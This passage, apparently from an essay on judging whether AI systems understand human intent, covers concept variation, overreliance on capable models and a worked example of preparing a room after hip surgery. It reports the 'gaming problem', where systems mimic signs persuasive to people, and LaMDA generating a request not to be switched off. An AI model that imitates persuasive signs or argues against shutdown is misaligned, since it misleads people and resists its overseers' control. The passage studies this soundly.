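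Some associations seem to come partly from language and partly from experience. Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018), in *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?*, found that people blind from an early age judged red heavier than yellow, but less strongly than sighted people did.

The comparison between blind people and AI systems is probably too favourable to the AI systems. As Yang and colleagues point out, blind people have touch and hearing. They also live among sighted people who react when they get a colour wrong. Blind people's success shows that a person can do without one kind of experience, but it doesn't show that an AI system can do without every kind.

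### People differ from each other too

People who share experience can still have different concepts. In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023) asked people how similar various things were and which features they had, then grouped the answers statistically. They estimated that even common nouns have at least ten to thirty distinguishable variants of meaning in the population. If a word had ten equally common variants, two people chosen at random would share one only 10 percent of the time, though the true chance is higher because some variants are more common than others. Participants tended to believe that others meant the same as they did.

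People probably differ over what "comfortable" means at least as much as they differ over what a common noun means. The woman may picture a deep, soft armchair, which is hard to get out of with a new hip. Her mother may want a firm, high one. The woman wants her mother to be comfortable, so she could be wrong about what would fulfil her own request. If somebody else grades the assistant's plan, their idea of comfort also affects the score.

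An AI system's misunderstandings may fall outside the range that people know, so the system may not be just one more party with slightly different concepts. A person who uses a word differently can usually still tell what others might mean by it.

### Expecting a model to succeed where a person would

People also have to use the few answers they have seen from a system to predict where else it will succeed. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) call the way people do this the *human generalisation function*. It maps a model's success or failure on one question to a person's belief about whether the model will succeed on another. The researchers collected about 19,000 examples of these generalisations across 79 tasks from two standard benchmarks. People's beliefs followed consistent patterns, which software could learn to predict.

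The models' actual successes did not always follow the same patterns. When mistakes are heavily penalized, more capable models such as GPT-4 can do worse than weaker ones on the questions people choose to give them. An invented example shows how. Suppose people trust a weak model with 60 questions out of 100, and it gets one of them wrong. A stronger model impresses them so much that they trust it with 90, and it gets ten wrong. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer loses 3 or more, the stronger model scores lower.

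| Cost of a mistake | Weak model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 58 | 70 |
| 20 points | 39 | −120 |

The stronger model answers more questions correctly and is the better choice when mistakes have minor consequences. It does far more harm when the consequences are serious, because people rely on it when they shouldn't.

Time spent together did not noticeably improve the match between officers and their commanders in Shattuck's study, so familiarity may not be enough to correct such expectations. Feedback on specific mistakes could help more. If the woman learns that her assistant gives good medical advice but is poor at judging whether a walking frame will fit past the bed, she can rely more on its medical advice and check whether the frame fits. But she would have to learn this again whenever the developer replaces the model.

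### The gaming problem

In an essay on *sentience*, the capacity to have feelings, the philosophers Kristin Andrews and Jonathan Birch describe a difficulty with judging AI systems by human signs, which they call the *gaming problem*. In the extract that YFile (2023) published, gaming means that a system without feelings uses human-generated training data to mimic behaviour likely to persuade people that it has them. The system doesn't have to intend to deceive. Birch (2024), in *Testing for Sentience in AI*, recalls the case of LaMDA, a language model that a Google engineer thought might have feelings. LaMDA, which Google had developed, had generated a request not to be switched off, but its training data already contained discussions of what would convince people that a machine was sentient.

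Birch contrasts this with animals in IEEE Spectrum's *Worry About Sentient AI*. When a mouse behaves as if it were in pain, the best explanation is that it is, because nobody has to worry that the mouse knows what people find persuasive. A mouse would be unlikely to behave that way without feelings, but a language model might well produce the same signs with or without them.

The same argument applies to signs of understanding. Suppose the assistant writes, "Getting up in the night will be the hardest part for her." From the nephew, this would suggest that he had imagined his grandmother's nights. The assistant, though, has probably read similar sentences in many accounts of recovery. If 90 percent of systems that will plan the room well write the sentence, and 80 percent of those that won't, a system that will plan well is only about 1.1 times as likely to write it. A tester can withhold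 facts about the mother to see whether the assistant's answers depend on them, but can't remove what the assistant has learned from other people's accounts of illness.

Training can also produce the signs of understanding directly. Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How does fine-tuning improve sensorimotor representations in large language models?*, trained GPT-4o-mini on people's ratings of how strongly they experience words through the senses and the body. They then measured how closely the model matched people in which words it treated as similar in these respects. The correlation rose from 0.19 to 0.72, although the model had gained no experience of the world beyond the ratings.

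This was more than memorisation, because training on English ratings also improved the results for Dutch words. But a model trained on sensory knowledge in question-and-answer form improved little at rating, and on 5 of 11 dimensions it did no better than the original. A tester who sees a high score on one kind of task therefore can't assume that the model will be able to use the same knowledge in another, such as arranging furniture.

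Gaming is a more serious problem for judging sentience than for judging understanding. A system could give every answer a sentient being would give and still feel nothing. But a system that gave the principal's answer in every situation that matters would have understood her intent as this reference defines it, however it had learned to do so. Gaming therefore raises the guess rate of familiar signs (the chance that a system shows them without having understood), but tests on unforeseen situations remain useful as long as the training data doesn't contain close equivalents.

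### What the woman can find out about the room

Much of the information needed to prepare the room is available in writing. Hospitals commonly tell people with a new hip to use a firm, high chair with arms, clear away rugs and cables, and keep things within reach to avoid bending. The assistant has probably read more such advice than the woman, who has never had the operation. It can also use written facts about this patient, such as her height and the surgeon's instructions. The woman can check whether it has understood the advice or only copied the list by asking what it would do if the only chair in the house that was high enough had no arms.

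She can check other things by their results, and should test the dangerous ones before her mother arrives, because a mistake could cause a fall. For example, she can lie on the bed and see whether she can reach the lamp without twisting, or walk to the bathroom in the dark with a stick. Once her mother is there, she can see whether her mother sleeps and gets up without help. Her mother may say that everything is lovely out of politeness, so it is better to watch whether she uses the chair. Good results show that the room works, but the assistant may have achieved them with a standard list that happened to suit this patient.

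It remains uncertain how the assistant would handle matters that no leaflet mentions and no early result reveals. The mother might prefer a slightly riskier walk to the bathroom over a commode that visitors can see. She might want the door half open to hear the family, even though it lets in a draught. The assistant may know that patients value dignity and company but not know how much this woman's mother would give up for them when she is tired and in pain. The woman can be wrong about this too, but she knows her mother and has been ill herself, so she has some idea of where her guesses are likely to be wrong.

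Testing the assistant on sixty random cases, as in the earlier bound on failure rates, would not require assuming that it errs as people do, but the woman can't stage sixty recoveries. She could instead give it sixty written descriptions of patients and rooms and ask the patients what they had wanted, but the descriptions would leave out whatever nobody thought to write down.
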